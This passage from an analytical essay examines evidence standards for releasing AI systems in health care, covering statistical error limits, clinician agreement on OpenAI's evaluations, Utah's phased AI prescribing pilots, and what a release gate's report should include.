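The company's original pass looks weak by this standard. A chatbot that fails on 5% of "refer" messages would fail on four or fewer out of 100 about 44% of the time, so a score of 96 out of 100 is little evidence that it fails less often than that. To meet the same 10% limit in a single test of 100 messages, it could fail on at most one.

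The guarantee takes a lot of expert time. In a test on questions about financial reports, the system could release an average of only 2.5% of answers with 1,000 evaluations and 24% with 5,000. On a harder subset, the method approved no rule in 30 attempts with 800 evaluations each, although one candidate rule had an error rate of only 1.5%. Every question therefore went to an expert, which is the right outcome when the evidence is limited.

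Cho and Sun assume a single fixed expert standard, under which each answer is either acceptable or not. If experts differ, the 5% limit holds only for the standard of the experts who judged the answers. If a second expert would reject 3% of the released answers that the first accepts, the error rate by the second expert's standard could be as high as 8%.

Their case study also excluded 377 of 8,872 questions (4.2%) because they could not reliably determine the answers. Among the remaining questions, 1.2% of the answers released under the usual rule were wrong. If the system released answers to the excluded questions as often as to the others, and all of those answers were wrong, the error rate would be 5.4%, above the limit. The real figure is probably lower, since some of those answers would be acceptable. But the guarantee doesn't cover these questions, and a company that used the system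 would still receive them.

### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI describes the 71% to 77% agreement between its clinicians on responses to sensitive conversations as "fair" reliability, but gives no coefficient, no interval and no separate figure for each topic. Kappa depends heavily on how many responses the clinicians considered undesirable:

| Share judged undesirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
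|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The table assumes that the clinicians were equally strict. Their agreement could be from slight to moderate on the Landis and Koch scale, depending on the row. One more published number would be enough to determine the level.

The percentages do limit how well the responses could have scored. Every disagreement includes one "undesirable" label, so with 23% to 29% disagreement, the average clinician must have rejected at least 11.5% to 14.5% of the responses. A gate that required 95% of these responses to satisfy an individual clinician would have failed. The responses came from more than one model, so the newest model alone could have done better.

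OpenAI's automated evaluations scored the new GPT-5 as 91% to 97% compliant with the company's written guides on separate sets of difficult conversations. The announcement has no figure for how often the automated grader agreed with the clinicians, so a reader can't tell how many of the compliant responses a psychiatrist would accept.

The clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. Disagreement over where to draw the line matters less for this comparison, because a strict clinician and a lenient one can both find the same reduction. OpenAI could show whether the clinicians did by publishing the reduction each one found.

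### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe, and physicians check less of their work as each pilot progresses. The first system, Doctronic's, renews existing prescriptions. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials told the state's medical board that a physician approves every renewal in phase one, reviews each one soon after it is issued in phase two, and checks only random samples in phase three. Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but the letter gives no numerical threshold.

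The published numbers are counts of cases. Doctronic has physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A second company, Nolla Health, began issuing new acne prescriptions in October. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes its three stages: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

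A required number of reviews sets how many cases physicians check, but not how many errors would stop the next phase. It also limits how low an error rate the reviews can establish. After 250 reviews with no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 100 it could be as high as 3%.

#### Agreement between the physicians

Utah's letter, its slides for the medical board and its status page for the pilot don't give a figure for how often physicians agree with one another. The slides, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but give neither percentage. The status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, includes Doctronic's own analyses of cases in which the AI and its supervising clinicians disagreed. The company rated the risk in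 these cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

The published percentages all compare the AI with physicians. Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports lower figures for the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. One or the other approved 97% of the renewals.

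These two figures allow a rough estimate of how well the physicians agree. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91, and the second approved about six of the other nine. The second physician did not review the 91. If the two physicians were interchangeable, the second would have declined about six of those 91. They would then agree on 88 of 100 renewals, with a kappa of about 0.27.

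| A renewal counts as appropriate if | Share of recommended renewals |
|---|---|
| The first physician approves it | 91% |
| Either physician approves it | 97% |
| Both physicians would approve it | About 85% (estimate) |

The 97% figure is one-sided because a second opinion could only raise it. The 85% figure assumes the physicians were interchangeable, and the second physician may have known what the first had decided. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

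Even agreement between the physicians would not be enough. The American College of Physicians objected in June 2026 that concordance between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, two physicians could read the same incomplete record and both approve the renewal.

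An independent review could fix both problems at modest cost. Two outside physicians would separately judge a random sample that included approved renewals, without seeing the AI's decisions. For part of the sample, they would question the patients themselves. The acne pilot's contract already allows something similar. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla share de-identified patient data with vetted outside auditors for "statistical validation".

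### A reporting table

Reporting guidelines for medical research cover much of what a gate's report should include. GRRAS (Kottner, Audigé and colleagues, 2011) is a 15-item checklist for studies of reliability and agreement. STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025) adapts a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests to AI. TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025) covers research on language models in health care and includes items on how people labelled the data.

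| What to report | Why the gate depends on it | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, their training and the rubric version | Another panel can repeat the labelling only with the same instructions, and one amendment can change many labels | GRRAS and TRIPOD-LLM cover the raters, and TRIPOD-LLM also covers their instructions |
| Agreement before adjudication | Raters who have settled their differences agree by definition | GRRAS covers whether the ratings were independent, and TRIPOD-LLM covers agreement between annotators |
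| The full table of labels | Readers can calculate any coefficient and see which way the disagreements run | GRRAS encourages detailed results; STARD-AI covers a table of the system's results against the reference |
| Agreement on each label | High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on the label that the gate counts | No separate item |
| One chance-corrected coefficient, with the reason for choosing it | The same labels can give 0.28 or 0.88, so the company should choose before seeing the results | GRRAS covers the statistical methods |
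| Intervals, and what was resampled | A small or clustered sample may not support the pass mark | GRRAS and STARD-AI |
| Borderline cases in their own row, with their share of real use | Otherwise the overall figure depends on how many borderline cases the company happened to include | STARD-AI covers variation in accuracy between groups |
| Treatment of contested cases, and the system's results on them | Exclusions narrow the safety claim | STARD-AI covers unclear reference results |
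| The gate's result under alternative labels | A few labels can reverse it | No separate item |

All three guidelines omit the last row because they are meant for research papers, which estimate how accurate a system is. A gate uses that estimate to decide whether to release the system. A change from 95.05% to 94.1% would hardly matter in a paper, but at the gate it stops a release.

For the chatbot, the entry in the last row would be "96% with the first panel's labels, 87% with the second's; two changes reverse the result". The company should decide in advance how to handle such a case. AGO allows "manual review" as an outcome between release and block, and a result that depends on the choice of panel is a good reason to use it. The medical director could read the ten disputed conversations before deciding.

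A second panel can label fewer than all 1,000 messages, because only messages that the chatbot answered can become new failures, and most of those will be clear. The company could send the panel every answered message on which a clinician disagreed or ticked "default used", plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample could catch messages that the first panel labelled confidently but wrongly, as the two clinicians did when they both labelled the rivaroxaban message "answer".
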